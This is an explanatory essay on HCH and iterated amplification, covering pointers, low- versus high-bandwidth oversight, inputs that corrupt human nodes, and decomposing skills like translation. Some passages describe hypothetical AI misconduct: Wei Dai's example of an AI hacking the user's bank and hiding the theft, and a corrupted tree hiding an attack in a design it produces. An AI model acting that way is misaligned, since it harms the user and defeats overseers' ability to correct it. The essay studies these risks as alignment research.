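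For example, a machine can add 1 to a binary number, starting from the last digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left, because it has to carry. If it reads a 0 or an empty cell, it writes 1 and stops. To add 1 to 1011 (eleven), it starts with its head on the final 1 and the other three digits in the left list. The pointer c stands for "1, then b", b for "0, then a", and a for "1, then nothing".

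| Node | Symbol under the head | Left list | Right list | What the node does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | c | empty | Writes 0 by making d, "0, then nothing"; opens c and finds 1 and b |
| Second | 1 | b | d | Writes 0 by making e, "0, then d"; opens b and finds 0 and a |
| Third | 0 | a | e | Writes 1 and stops |

The tape now holds 1100 from left to right, which is twelve in binary. The three nodes would see no more than they do here if the number had a billion digits and ended in 011, because moving the head takes one item off one list and adds one to the other, however long the lists are.

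One-way pointers are enough for a list, though Ought and Hubinger both suggest pointers in both directions. One-way pointers also suit immutable messages better, because if neighbouring items pointed to each other, changing one item would mean replacing both its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on to the ends of the list.

The method works for any Turing machine, so nodes with a fixed-size view can run any program. They can use the same rules for every program, because a universal Turing machine reads the program from its tape. Universal machines exist with as few as four states and six symbols.

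Hubinger's proof in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* uses lists of this kind to show that strong HCH can solve every decidable problem, meaning any problem for which some program always finishes with the right answer. His nodes also copy the original problem at each step, which takes longer for longer problems, but they could leave it on the tape instead. The proof requires pointers that nobody can tamper with. In the updated list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, only two proposals for training AI reach the class of decidable problems, and both use pointers.

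Pointers also reduce the number of calls needed for the 1,000-step program from about 10^477 in weak HCH to about 1,000, because each node passes on the entire tape as two labels and no node has to recalculate it. If each step takes one operation to open a list and one to send the result, a billion operations are enough for 500 million steps.

For the same reason, a deep tree with pointers can no longer compute more than a chain of workers who leave notes for each other. A note containing two pointers can represent a tape of any length. Ought observes that both recursion and simple iteration become computationally universal with pointers.

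Very few of these steps would need a person. Ought points out that memoisation works especially well with pointers, because a stored response can be reused whatever lies behind the labels the node didn't open. Four states and six symbols give 24 combinations. In each case, a node that opens a list finds one of six symbols or the end of the list, so a person would face fewer than 200 different views, even if the program ran for a billion steps. The nodes' behaviour still fits in a finite table, but the table now describes how to take one step, and the tree's memory is stored outside it.

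### What the labels leave out

A node's view stays the same size only because nodes handle labels without reading what the labels stand for. A computer would store each pointer as an address, which needs 30 bits to tell a billion objects apart. If nodes had to read these addresses, their context would need to grow with the size of the memory, though slowly. If each address were capped at 30 bits, the tree could use at most about 1.07 billion objects.

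A node that sees only a few pointers at a time can call them [red] and [blue], provided something outside the node keeps track of what those names refer to. So a node with constant context reads a fixed amount, but the information it passes along may still grow without limit. Budgets raise a similar issue, since the number one billion takes 30 bits to write. A node can ignore the figure if it passes on everything it has left, but not if it has to divide the budget among several helpers.

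Labels also don't help a node find the right object if it hasn't been given the pointer. In the memory with 30 levels, finding a particular cell takes 30 choices between left and right, which together contain the same 30 bits as the cell's address. The nodes can divide the choices so that each makes only one, but they still need to be told which way to go.

For most questions, nobody knows in advance which address to look up. A tree with pointers can check the 300-page novel for contradictions, which weak HCH could not do, by giving each node two pages to compare. There are 44,850 pairs of pages, so at ten minutes a pair this takes about 7,500 hours. If a contradiction shows only when three pages are read together, there are about 4.5 million combinations, which take about 740,000 hours at the same rate. A reader who remembers that the heroine's eyes were blue in the second chapter can turn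 directly to the right page.

The tree can reduce the work by making an index. One set of nodes could note every fact about each character, and another could compare only the facts about the same person. But someone has to realise that eye colour is worth noting. Nodes also have to trust the words around a pointer. If a node receives the message "the facts about the heroine are in [green]" and half of them are missing, it will see nothing wrong when it opens [green].

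To catch mistakes of this kind, Ought proposes a command that makes the entire tree of questions and answers available through a pointer. Nodes could then examine the computation they belong to and look for failures that aren't visible from any single position. Ought warns that this may be circular. Understanding a huge computation by viewing a small part at a time is probably difficult for the same reasons as solving any other complex problem that way, so the method might require the ability it is meant to provide.

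### Links between branches

In a tree, a node receives answers only from the copies it has asked. A commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* doubted that this is enough, using the example of a program that looks ahead in a game, with one node for each position. Answers from below are enough if the lines of play are unrelated. But a discovery in one line, such as a recurring trap, may be useful in another, and then the branches seem to need direct links. AlphaGo can do without them because the network that evaluates its positions learns only between games. The commenter argued that a program that improved its evaluations during the search would need direct links.

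Christiano replied that the tree can simulate any such link. If a node needs something from another branch, it can run that entire branch again as a subquestion.

This settles what the tree can compute, but the repetition can take a huge amount of computation. Each time a node consults a branch of a million nodes, it adds another million nodes to the tree. If branches keep learning from each other, the number of nodes multiplies. Suppose ten branches work for ten rounds, and after each round every branch reads the notes of all ten. To find out what they know at the end, the root asks ten questions about round ten. Each of these leads to ten questions about round nine, and so on, down to ten billion questions about round one. Across all the rounds, only 100 of the questions are different, one for each branch in each round.

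With pointers, the tree can do the same work with about 100 calls to the branches. After each round, a coordinating node gathers the notes into one message and gives every branch a pointer to it. The branches still don't talk to each other directly, and Christiano's rule against changes prevents them from holding a live conversation. A pointer to an agent leads to that agent as it was at one moment, so if branch three asks branch seven a question, only branch three gets the pointer to the version of branch seven that remembers being asked. With Zhu's shared memory, any branch could post a discovery for all the others to see, but the nodes would then need the conventions about changes that Christiano wanted to avoid.

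Christiano's other answer was that the amount of computation the full tree needs hardly matters, because in training one call to the model replaces an entire branch. He accepts that the tree's efficiency affects how many rounds of amplification are needed. The model also has to predict what the branch it replaces would have found without carrying out the search, and for that it needs to read whatever the answer depends on, not just labels. In the example with ten branches, every set of notes draws on all ten sets from the round before, so one bad prediction could introduce errors into every branch in the next round.

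## How small would the context have to be, and why so small?

In the version of HCH that Christiano considered most likely to stay secure as it grows, each node sees very little, perhaps a single short sentence. People usually picture a larger context, with someone reading a page or two and thinking it over. William Saunders distinguished the two versions in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), calling them low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth oversight, respectively.

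Under high-bandwidth oversight, the person at each node has between 15 minutes and a day. They accept any request in ordinary language, read as much of the material as time allows, and can look at any answers to their subquestions. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 3,750 words in 15 minutes and 120,000 in an eight-hour day.

Under low-bandwidth oversight, a node handles only inputs from a fixed, finite set, and this applies to the answers it gets back as well as to its question. It can still pass on larger things unread, as in meta-execution. The sets in question have between 10^8 and 10^30 members. Picking one item from 10^8 takes about 27 bits, and picking one from 10^30 takes about 100. Saunders converts these sizes into more familiar units:

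| Kind of input | Set of 10^8 (27 bits) | Set of 10^30 (100 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The first row allows the most words because ordinary text is partly predictable, but its figures are probably too generous, since they imply about 2.6 bits per word. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, or roughly three to seven bits per word. On that estimate, 27 bits can encode four to eight words and 100 bits can encode 14 to 30. Fifteen minutes of reading comes to more than 10,000 bits, so even the shortest high-bandwidth task involves far more information than the larger of the two sets allows.

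### Inputs that corrupt a node

The limit is so small because some inputs might turn a helpful person into a saboteur. Christiano calls such an input an attack. It could be a misleading philosophical argument, a blackmail threat, or a human equivalent of the doctored images that fool image-recognition software.

Random lapses are easier to deal with than attacks. If a person feels a destructive urge on one day in a million, three copies who vote on each decision will almost never have two bad days at once. Voting doesn't help against an attack, because the copies are all the same person and an argument that persuades one will persuade the others. The first copy to be persuaded can also pass the argument on in its messages.

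Nobody can check every page of text that a node might receive, but people could search very simple inputs for attacks in advance. Christiano therefore hopes that a group can keep splitting a complicated question until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack. The limit on each node must then be low enough to exclude all attacks but high enough to admit the pieces that are too simple to split further. No limit will work if some of those pieces are complex enough to contain an attack.

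### Complexity as rarity

To make this precise, Christiano needed a measure of how complex a question is. He imagines being asked to come up with a question at random. He first chooses a strategy for doing so from all the strategies he could use without malice. He might type random characters, for example, or ask about something that happened to him. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, the complexity of Q is

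k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in 10^8 draws has about 27. Complexity here means rarity rather than length, so a nursery rhyme may be simpler than twelve random letters, because someone is much more likely to think of it.

One of the strategies does most of the work in the argument. Half of the time, the process draws a question in the usual way, works out which subquestions would arise in answering it, and picks one of those at random. Suppose every question has N subquestions. A subquestion Q′ then has a probability of at least

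µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q1) + µ(Q2) + ...) / 2N,

where Q1, Q2 and so on are all the questions that would lead someone to ask Q′. The 2 is there because the process uses this strategy half of the time, and the N because it picks one subquestion out of N.

Christiano considers the case of 16 subqueries, where 2N is 32. Q′ must be simpler than its parent if the parent accounts for less than 1/32 of the combined probability of all the possible parents. Since 32 is 2^5, each subquery has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent. Someone who saw only the subquery would then have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the parent.

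In his example, the subquery is "when did [a] happen?", where [a] is a pointer to some event. A node might ask this to find out whether the event helped cause the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu, and you can't tell which from the wording. The table shows what the formula guarantees for N = 16 if all possible parents are equally likely and each has a complexity of 40 bits.

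| Possible parents | Bits discarded about the parent | Subquery's complexity is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45 bits |
| 32 | 5 | 40 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 | 35 bits |
| About a million | 20 | 25 bits |

If every subquery discarded 10 bits, each level of the tree would reduce complexity by at least 5 bits. Going from 100 bits to 27 would then take at most 15 levels, though with 16 subqueries per node the fifteenth level has about 10^18 nodes. But useful subqueries might not discard this much. A question about an obscure topic often reveals what the asker is working on, and the first row of the table shows that such a subquery could even be more complex than its parent.

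Christiano warned that this could not be the right definition and expected to find a better one. He thought a better analysis would need the network of links between subquestions and questions to be a small-set expander, which roughly means that any small group of subquestions links to many questions outside the group. Without this property, a cluster of peculiar questions could keep leading to one another and never get simpler. He later added that meta-execution can't make the tree secure on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

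### Where the two figures come from

The figure of 10^8 is roughly the number of questions Christiano thought a team could test. A person who produces one question every 30 seconds in a 40-hour week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million, a fiftieth of 10^8. He expected to make up the difference because one attempt can yield many questions, and because people looking for attacks should find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would.

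He said he would be surprised if the search found an attack that worked on a thoughtful AI researcher who had been briefed on every known danger. If it did, more preparation might remove the weakness. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 queries would contain no attack, felt fairly unsafe assuming the same of numbers like 10^30, and did not know where in between the attacks would start. These are one researcher's estimates, and no test could confirm the upper one, because even with searches a thousand times as efficient as random sampling, ten people would need about 5 × 10^20 years to cover 10^30 queries.

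Christiano's figures refer to randomly drawn queries, while Saunders treats them as the size of the set of inputs that a node may receive. This difference affects how much a successful test proves. If the set has 10^8 members, people can test every one. If none works as an attack, a node that rejects all other inputs will never receive an attack, however large the tree, provided the person reacts to each input the same way every time.

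Finding no attacks in 10^8 random draws shows only that attacks are rare. We could be 95% confident that they make up fewer than about 3 in 10^8 draws. A tree whose nodes receive 10^12 queries drawn the same way could still encounter about 30,000 attacks, and one might be enough to compromise the tree if it spreads. The bound also doesn't cover an adversary who chooses what to send the tree, because those inputs aren't random draws.

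Christiano comes closer to describing a fixed set when he says the restricted person can answer only the billion most common queries. The two readings are related because probabilities add up to 1, so at most 10^8 questions can each have a probability of 10^-8 or more. But a question with a probability of exactly 10^-8 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10^8 random draws. To check every question in the set, the testers would have to list them and test each one.

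The size of a set also doesn't determine how long its members are. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^8 two-word phrases, but a set of the same size could instead contain carefully chosen 20-word sentences, and a node could do much more with those. The word counts in Saunders's table therefore apply when a node must accept any text of a given kind. Designers who choose the set could make better use of the same 27 bits.

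The limit also has to cover everything a node reads. Suppose there are 10^8 possible messages, and a node reads a question and two answers. It could face 10^24 combinations, or 80 bits, and an attack could span all three messages. To keep the number of combinations within 10^8, each message would have to come from a set of about 460.

### Replacing the person with a table

A finite set of inputs fits in a table, as with the capped questions of weak HCH, and Saunders points out that such a table could replace the person. The designers would record the person's response to every input, several times if the responses vary. At 200,000 inputs each per year, 500 people could fill in a table of 10^8 rows in a year. A table of 10^30 rows exists only in theory, but the argument still applies.

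We can test any claim about what low-bandwidth oversight can achieve by imagining a tree in which every node looks up a row in the table instead of thinking. This amplified table gives the same answers as the low-bandwidth tree, so anyone who doubts that the table could do a task should also doubt that the low-bandwidth tree could.

The test rules out appeals to human judgement that isn't in any row of the table. In a low-bandwidth tree, a person at a node can notice that something seems wrong with a plan only if the problem shows up in some combination of a few words, and the person would have reacted to those same words when the designers were filling in the table. The test doesn't prove that the tree is weak, because nodes with pointers can run any program using a table of fewer than 200 rows, so a table of 10^8 rows is ample for computation.

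In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, asked what purpose the people still served. He argued that if they can't use their natural ability to understand other people, they act as "human transistors" who carry out a mechanical procedure, and the designers might as well program a computer to do it.

Christiano gave two reasons to continue. The more important, in his view, was that the designers might find a procedure that works but is exponentially slow, and training by amplification could produce a model that gets similar results quickly. The other was that people who see only small inputs can still express much more than hand-written code can. Wei Dai replied that the first reason doesn't require a person, since the slow procedure could take the person's place. Christiano accepted that this might happen and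 put the chance at about 50% if amplification works.

The second reason depends on whether it's easier to instruct people than to write a program. Another participant in the same discussion gave the example of asking what a sentence would mean if one of its words had a particular sense. A program could do this with a dictionary, but if there were no dictionaries, preparing a person for the question would take much less effort than compiling a dictionary. Wei Dai objected that dictionaries do exist, and wouldn't be very expensive to produce if they didn't. Still, at this scale, a person listing the likely meanings of a short expression draws on a lifetime of reading, and the table would record their answers without anyone having to explain how they reached them.

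### Capability and safety pull in opposite directions

The case that HCH would be capable is easiest to make with long contexts. A person with an hour and a few pages can apply common sense to a request, write a summary for a colleague, or recognise that a problem needs an expert, and we know roughly what large groups of such people can do. A commenter on Saunders's post observed that these intuitions apply less as the bandwidth falls, so we have to work out what a low-bandwidth tree can do by explicit reasoning.

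Safety is easiest to argue for with short contexts, because people can test short inputs in advance. In a high-bandwidth tree, every extra node is another chance for someone to read something that corrupts them. But a small context protects only the individual node. In Saunders's example, a tree splits the question of what a user wants it to do into what the user's values are and which action is best according to those values. Neither question would corrupt anyone, but together they lead the tree to choose an action based on an approximate and possibly wrong account of the user's values. To avoid such mistakes, the designers have to work out beforehand how to split questions safely, whereas a person at a high-bandwidth node might notice the problem.

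In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Saunders suggested that nodes with more information could be competent but might end up working against the user, while nodes with very restricted inputs could avoid this but might not be competent enough to be useful. He was unsure whether any size in between would make nodes both competent enough and safe enough.

One proposal is to have a high-bandwidth tree design the low-bandwidth one. Another commenter on Saunders's post objected that a corrupted tree could hide an attack in the design, which might then corrupt the people who check it. The reply was that the high-bandwidth tree could be fairly small. Perhaps an attack would be likely in a tree of 10^20 nodes but not in one of 10^15, which would still be large enough to finish the design. If one node in 10^18 meets an attack, the larger tree would meet a hundred on average,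 and the smaller one would have about a 0.1% chance of meeting any.

Without such a link, evidence for one version does little to support the other. Saunders warns against finding HCH plausible by picturing people with an hour to think, and then also counting Christiano's optimism, which was mostly about the low-bandwidth version. If people with 15 minutes each solved a problem from a mathematics textbook that none of them had studied, that would be encouraging for high-bandwidth oversight, but it would not show that anyone could split each 15-minute task into 27-bit pieces. Likewise, searching 10^8 short queries and finding no problems would not show what a ten-page document might do to its reader. Failures of capability do carry over from the high-bandwidth version to the low-bandwidth one, because a person who sees only a few words can do nothing that they couldn't do with more to read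 and more time.

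## What happens to skills that only work on the whole input?

Translators can often translate a sentence well without being able to explain how they chose the words. In 2018 Wei Dai used this to argue that dividing a task into small pieces can destroy an ability that every person in the tree has. A tree of expert translators might therefore translate worse than any one of them working alone.

His argument starts from how people learn. A translator reads many sentences together with their translations, and this changes the connections in their brain, much as training changes the weights of a neural network. The translator can't inspect those connections or write down what they contain, and can only use them by reading a sentence in its context and seeing which translation comes to mind. The brain didn't learn from fragments like three words from the middle of a sentence, so a translator who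 sees only those words can't use most of the skill. Adding more nodes doesn't help, because each of them also reads only a fragment.

Distillation doesn't restore the skill either, because the model learns from the tree's translations, mistakes included.

If nodes can't use the translator's skill, the tree has to translate by some other method, and the argument doesn't rule out that this method could be good.

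### One sentence in three pieces

Translating pronouns is a convenient test. Ernest Davis pointed out in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (2016) that English "they" becomes "ils" or "elles" in French, so a translator may have to work out who "they" are. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) mentions a similar problem in German, where "it" becomes "sie" for a shovel (die Schaufel, feminine) and "er" for a rake (der Rechen, masculine).

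In the sentence "She dug the hole with the shovel instead of the rake because it was, as her neighbour had told her that morning, far too flimsy", "it" is the rake, so the German is "er". If the sentence ended with "much sturdier", "it" would be the shovel and the German would be "sie". The right pronoun depends on "flimsy", which comes twelve words after "it". Suppose three nodes each read one piece of the sentence.

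| Piece | What the node can report | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| "She dug the hole with the shovel instead of the rake" | A translation of this piece, with three nouns: a neuter hole, a feminine shovel and a masculine rake | Whether a later pronoun refers to any of them |
| "because it was, as her neighbour had told her that morning," | That a reason follows, and that "it" could be "er", "sie" or "es" | What "it" is |
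| "far too flimsy" | That something is too weak for its purpose | What is too weak, or for what purpose |

A fourth node that combines the reports can still get the pronoun right. It asks, "Which is too flimsy for digging, a shovel or a rake?" and a copy that has never seen the sentence answers "a rake". This works because we can put the reason "er" is correct into a short question. The second node must also notice that the pronoun is undecided.

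Wei Dai's argument applies more strongly when nobody can explain a choice, as when one of two near-synonyms just sounds right. He also worried about ambiguities that nobody notices. People with a shallow understanding of a language often don't realise that a sentence has a second meaning, so they don't ask about it.

He asked Christiano to show how a tree would find the meaning of a 20-word sentence. Christiano proposed trying every way of cutting the sentence in two, listing the plausible meanings of each part, and judging how well each pair of meanings fits together. Other nodes would do the same with the parts. Twenty words contain 210 phrases of one or more consecutive words, and there are 1,330 ways to cut one of those phrases in two. That is manageable if the system stores and reuses its answers (memoisation), but otherwise the method needs over a billion calls.

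The method gave Christiano the more obvious meaning. Wei Dai also had a subtler one in mind, and Christiano took it to mean that the undisciplined children tended to be unable to sit still. Christiano thought that to find this second meaning, the tree might have to search a very large database for another idiomatic use of the words, or go through similar meanings that a writer could have confused with the first. Dividing up the sentence was not enough, because the evidence for the second meaning was in how people use such phrases elsewhere.

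### Giving up the skill

Christiano accepted that some human abilities can't be broken down, but proposed breaking tasks down anyway. In translation, for example, no translator in the tree would look at a whole sentence, so quality would fall. After enough rounds of amplification, the system might contain no knowledge of French and be able to do little more than recommend an English–French dictionary.

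Christiano thought losing such skills could be acceptable because he didn't need the tree to keep every skill of the people in it. It would still have to reason well and have a good policy for using outside information, including human experts. The system could then learn French much as a student does, building up knowledge in a stored state that later steps could consult. He argued that this state could be as rich as anything a directly trained agent would have learned.

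Outside information can mislead or corrupt whoever uses it, so the system would have to weigh each source's benefits against its risks. Christiano claimed only to have perhaps separated this problem from the problem of training the agent, not to have removed it.

### What the outside help would have to do

Most knowledge of a language doesn't fit into a list of words, so a dictionary isn't enough to translate well. Christiano returned to the subject in 2020, in *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem*, and remarked in the comments that a person with a Spanish–English dictionary is "a mediocre translator".

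Hiring translators would restore the missing skill at once, since they could read whole sentences. If the system needed a million translated sentences of 20 words each, translators working at 2,500 words a day would take 8,000 working days, or about a year for 32 people. Libraries already hold far more translated text than that. The labour is affordable, but the system also has to decide what to show the translators and how far to trust their translations.

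Wei Dai objected that this moves the security problem without solving it. A long text that could corrupt a node could also corrupt an outside translator, and the system would then learn from corrupted work. If the system sent only short fragments to be safe, the translators couldn't use their skill any more than the nodes could. In the comments on *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano agreed that anyone who learns from a useful but possibly harmful source has this problem, and that the solution depends on the source. He said the solution for translators would involve reasoning about human psychology.

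The system could instead learn from text alone. *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* describes a hypothetical model that has become fluent in English and in Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*, although nobody speaks both. Two AI debaters disagree about whether the word "qapla" means "great success" or "minor success". They can point to phrases that contain the word, but each phrase is only weak evidence. If each use favoured "great" by odds of 11 to 10, reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take 49 uses.

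A tree can easily add up the evidence from 49 phrases. But each phrase counts as evidence only if the debaters agree on what the rest of it means, and settling that may be no simpler than settling the original dispute. The model may also be unable to retrieve the evidence, just as speakers of a language can't list the conversations that taught them a word. Christiano wrote that he knew of no strategy for such problems that would keep working as models improved.

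Christiano had what he called a vague hope of training a helper model to explain Klingon phrases to a person. The person would use the explanations to predict the next word in a Klingon text, and training would reward the helper when the predictions were good. The person would later use the same helper to judge translations. But good predictions don't guarantee true explanations. One reader pointed out that if the next word is "pineapple", the helper could give the word away, or invent a story about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Christiano still thought the scheme might work passably for translation, because designers could favour helpers that mostly explain what terms mean.

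In 2018 Wei Dai could see no way for a tree to match the best translation software except by having its nodes act as human transistors and carry out the software's calculations step by step. Christiano thought the nodes could do better than the software by working through explicit questions about grammar, idioms and usage. Wei Dai replied that learning this much linguistics might be harder for a model than learning to translate. Christiano accepted this limitation, since the approach needs a model that can learn the subtasks as well as the task itself.

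Mistakes are also harder to correct in a tree. When a neural network mistranslates a sentence, training can adjust all its weights a little. A tree might use a large branch to assess each of two possible meanings of a sentence, then pick the wrong meaning. Wei Dai asked how anyone would know which of the many small judgements to change. Saunders suggested working down from the correct answer and asking at each node how its subanswers should have differed. Christiano preferred to add the failure to a store of experience to inform later decisions.

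### Recognising a cat from one pixel

Recognising a picture seems to be another skill that needs the whole input, but Christiano was more optimistic about it after playing three rounds of a game. Two debaters see an image and make competing claims about it to a judge. One says it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, then supports this by claiming that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims get simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at.

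Christiano concluded that an honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as fairly strong evidence that amplification could classify images, because a tree could follow the same chain of claims in the other direction, from pixels to lines to ears to cats.

Three informal rounds are not much evidence, and the debaters have an advantage over the tree because they have seen the whole picture and know which part to argue about. In an image of 256 × 256 pixels, they can get from the full picture to one pixel in eight steps if each step narrows the dispute to a quarter of the area. A tree that doesn't know where the ears are may have to examine all 65,536 pixels. It could do that, but it would also need to know which patterns to look for.

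Someone else who tried the game found that the debaters conveyed most of their information by drawing boxes around the ears, eyes and nose. The judge could interpret the boxes because he was already good at recognising pictures. Lies about contrast were harder to expose than lies about a single pixel. In one round, a player revealed a dark grey pixel as part of a pupil, which was only weak evidence of the pupil's shape.

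The published experiment by OpenAI doesn't test the step from pixels to cats either. Its debaters took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, a program trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% when the pixels were random to 88.9% when debaters chose them. But the judge received all six together and used a skill learned from thousands of examples. In the newer *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, the judge likewise classifies an image from 4 of its 36 cells.

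Images are easier to break down than sentences in one respect, because a dispute about an image can end with a pixel that anyone can check. In a dispute about the shovel and the rake, everyone can already see all the words, so if the debaters disagree about what a phrase conveys, the evidence is in other texts and in years of experience with the language.

Wei Dai pointed out that some images pose the same difficulty as sentences. People can reliably tell apart photographs of two people who look alike without being able to say how they differ. The debaters can see every pixel but don't know which ones to cite. A tree can therefore reproduce a perceptual skill when people can put the relevant features into words, and the pixel game is little evidence that it can do so otherwise.

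### Understanding what the user wants

Wei Dai used translation mainly as an analogy. His post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* is about what he called corrigibility, a person's ability to help a user while keeping the user in control. People use this ability when they work out what a request means and divide it into smaller tasks. He suspected that much of it is as hard to put into words as a translator's skill. If the tree also splits up the work of interpreting requests, its nodes may take them too literally and have no sense of what the user would object to.

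He gave an example in which a user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI hacks into the user's bank because it doesn't know that the user thinks this is wrong. Christiano considered this a failure of competence that a capable system could probably avoid. He would call the AI incorrigible if it hid the theft so that the user couldn't correct it. He hoped to start with nodes that never work against the user in this way, and to have the tree get better at understanding people as it grows. Wei Dai then acknowledged that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. Christiano still found the post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his plan.

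Saunders suggested giving the people at each node a manual on how requests can go wrong when a tree breaks them into small questions. Wei Dai couldn't think of a way to train people for such small inputs without turning them back into human transistors.

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders concluded that people first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and an AI trained on a low-bandwidth tree then learns from that explicit reasoning rather than really learning to reason from people. He thought the tree might make up for lost skills by searching through possible solutions, or by working out when it can safely learn from people who are vulnerable to attack. Either way, the tree could reach its answers quite differently from a person.

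In 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 in *Prize for probable problems* for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One possible obstacle he listed was that some parts of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to divide safely. He awarded $5,000 to Wei Dai's post and the surrounding discussion, $2,000 to Saunders's post, and $3,000 to Eric Langlois, who argued that a tree of secure nodes could still run a harmful program hidden in its input.

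In the comments there, Wei Dai argued that the method could be safe if it broke tasks into small enough pieces, or match the best AI systems if it didn't, but not both. Christiano replied that he was trying to match only particular techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. He said the risks of making an AI more capable by having it copy human experts would be a separate problem.

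This reply doesn't cover skills a model acquires during its own training. Suppose a model learns to find strings of up to 20 binary digits that pass some test. It finds them quickly because it has learned that a clue in the problem usually reveals the first digit, though it can't report this. The next round of amplification needs a string of 21 digits, so a node asks one copy of the model to find a string that starts with 0 and another to find one that starts with 1. Both questions already fix the first digit, so the shortcut no longer saves any work. One participant suggested also training the model to estimate how likely each half of the search is to succeed, so that the node can try the better half first. That would recover this shortcut, but it might not recover shortcuts that take a different form.

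## Does being able to run any program mean being able to reason about anything?

A tree of small-context nodes can run any program if its messages contain pointers, but someone has to supply the program. For most hard questions nobody has such a program, so the tree must work out how to reach an answer and tell good answers from bad ones.

Computational universality is the ability to run any program, given enough steps and storage. Nodes with pointers get it from a table of fewer than 200 rows. Reasoning universality is the ability to reach, with enough copies or time, any conclusion that good reasoning could reach. Christiano's plan needs reasoning universality, which computational universality doesn't guarantee.

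In mathematics, a tree that can run any program can also find a proof of any theorem that has one. A computer can check a fully written-out proof line by line, so the tree could go through every possible string of symbols in order of length, check each one, and stop when it finds a proof of the theorem. No node needs any mathematical insight. If the proof has a million symbols from an alphabet of 100, the search may go through about 10^2,000,000 strings, but with enough computation it would still find the proof.

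We can't mechanically check whether a tax reform would reduce poverty or whether a philosophical argument is sound. A tree could list every possible answer to such questions too, but its nodes would still have to judge those answers.

### Chains of small insights

Zhu argues for reasoning universality in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. Zhu claims that every difficult or creative insight comes from a chain of smaller, easier ones.

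Zhu, for example, splits work on a hard mathematical problem, which seems impossible to divide up, into thinking of possible approaches and then trying each one. Trying an approach may lead to new problems, which nodes can split in the same way. To think of approaches, nodes can look for features that the problem shares with already solved problems, examining one feature at a time.

Zhu also argues that if a tree can reproduce one person thinking for a long time, it can reproduce a team of such people, then a team of teams, and eventually all the intellectual work of an economy the size of the United States. The starting assumption is doubtful, because people in real organisations have usually spent years learning their jobs, and it isn't obvious that many short-lived nodes can together reproduce someone with that experience.

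The argument applies only to reasoners above some threshold. Zhu reports that Christiano thinks chimpanzees are below it and most humans past a certain level of intelligence are above it. Zhu defines a universal reasoner as one who can implement any Turing machine "via reflection". Reflection is essential to the definition because anyone who can follow a short table of rules can run a Turing machine. A universal reasoner must also come up with useful programs by thinking, for example by realising that a problem calls for a systematic search.

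The physicist David Deutsch describes a similar "jump to universality" in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A critic replied that people have finite memories and can't wipe and reload their brains, so built-in ways of thinking may permanently limit them. Pointers give HCH as much memory as it needs, but they don't help with built-in ways of thinking, because every node is the same person with the same blind spots.

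A threshold doesn't have to mean a sudden change in ability. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes a view it attributes to Yudkowsky and others, that AI systems will become sharply more capable once they reach general intelligence. One reader agreed that universality is all-or-nothing but expected the abilities behind it to grow gradually, as water warms steadily before it boils.

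### Two billion years of reflection

Zhu thinks the claim seems implausible mainly because we have poor intuitions about very long periods of thought. To illustrate, Zhu estimates how long someone with an IQ of 120 who knows only arithmetic would need to prove Fermat's last theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

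| Premise | Running total | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with an IQ of 180 could prove the theorem in 2,000 years | 2,000 years | The evidence comes from a community, not from one person |
| Someone with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to match one year of that person's progress | 200,000 years | The rate has to hold for the hardest ideas as well as the easiest |
| Someone with an IQ of 140 needs 100 years to match one year at 160 | 20 million years | More time produces more ideas, but not better judgement about which to pursue |
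| Someone with an IQ of 120 needs 100 years to match one year at 140 | 2 billion years | Mistakes have far longer to build up |

Zhu supports the first premise by noting that people with IQs under 180 made most of the progress in mathematics. But those people taught and corrected one another, and they had different talents. The figure of 180 is also largely guesswork, because only about one person in 20 million would score that high and no test can measure such scores reliably.

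The other premises state how much extra time makes up for less ability. A rate of 100 to 1 might be more than enough for discovering facts about divisibility but far too low for inventing a new branch of geometry, which may require holding many ideas in mind at once. Someone with more time but less judgement may also spend most of that time on unpromising ideas. Mistakes are less of a worry in mathematics, where people can check proofs, than in subjects where an early error might mislead everyone who builds on it.

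The exact rate matters little. If each step took 1,000 years instead of 100, the total would still be finite, at 2 trillion years. The calculation fails only if no amount of time can make up for the missing ability at some step.

Christiano's own view implies that there is such a step. If Zhu's rate continued to hold, a person with an IQ of 60 would need 2 × 10^15 years, and a chimpanzee would presumably need a longer but finite time. Christiano thinks no amount of time would be enough for a chimpanzee. The rate must therefore stop holding at some point, and the calculation doesn't show whether that point is far below an IQ of 120 or just above it.

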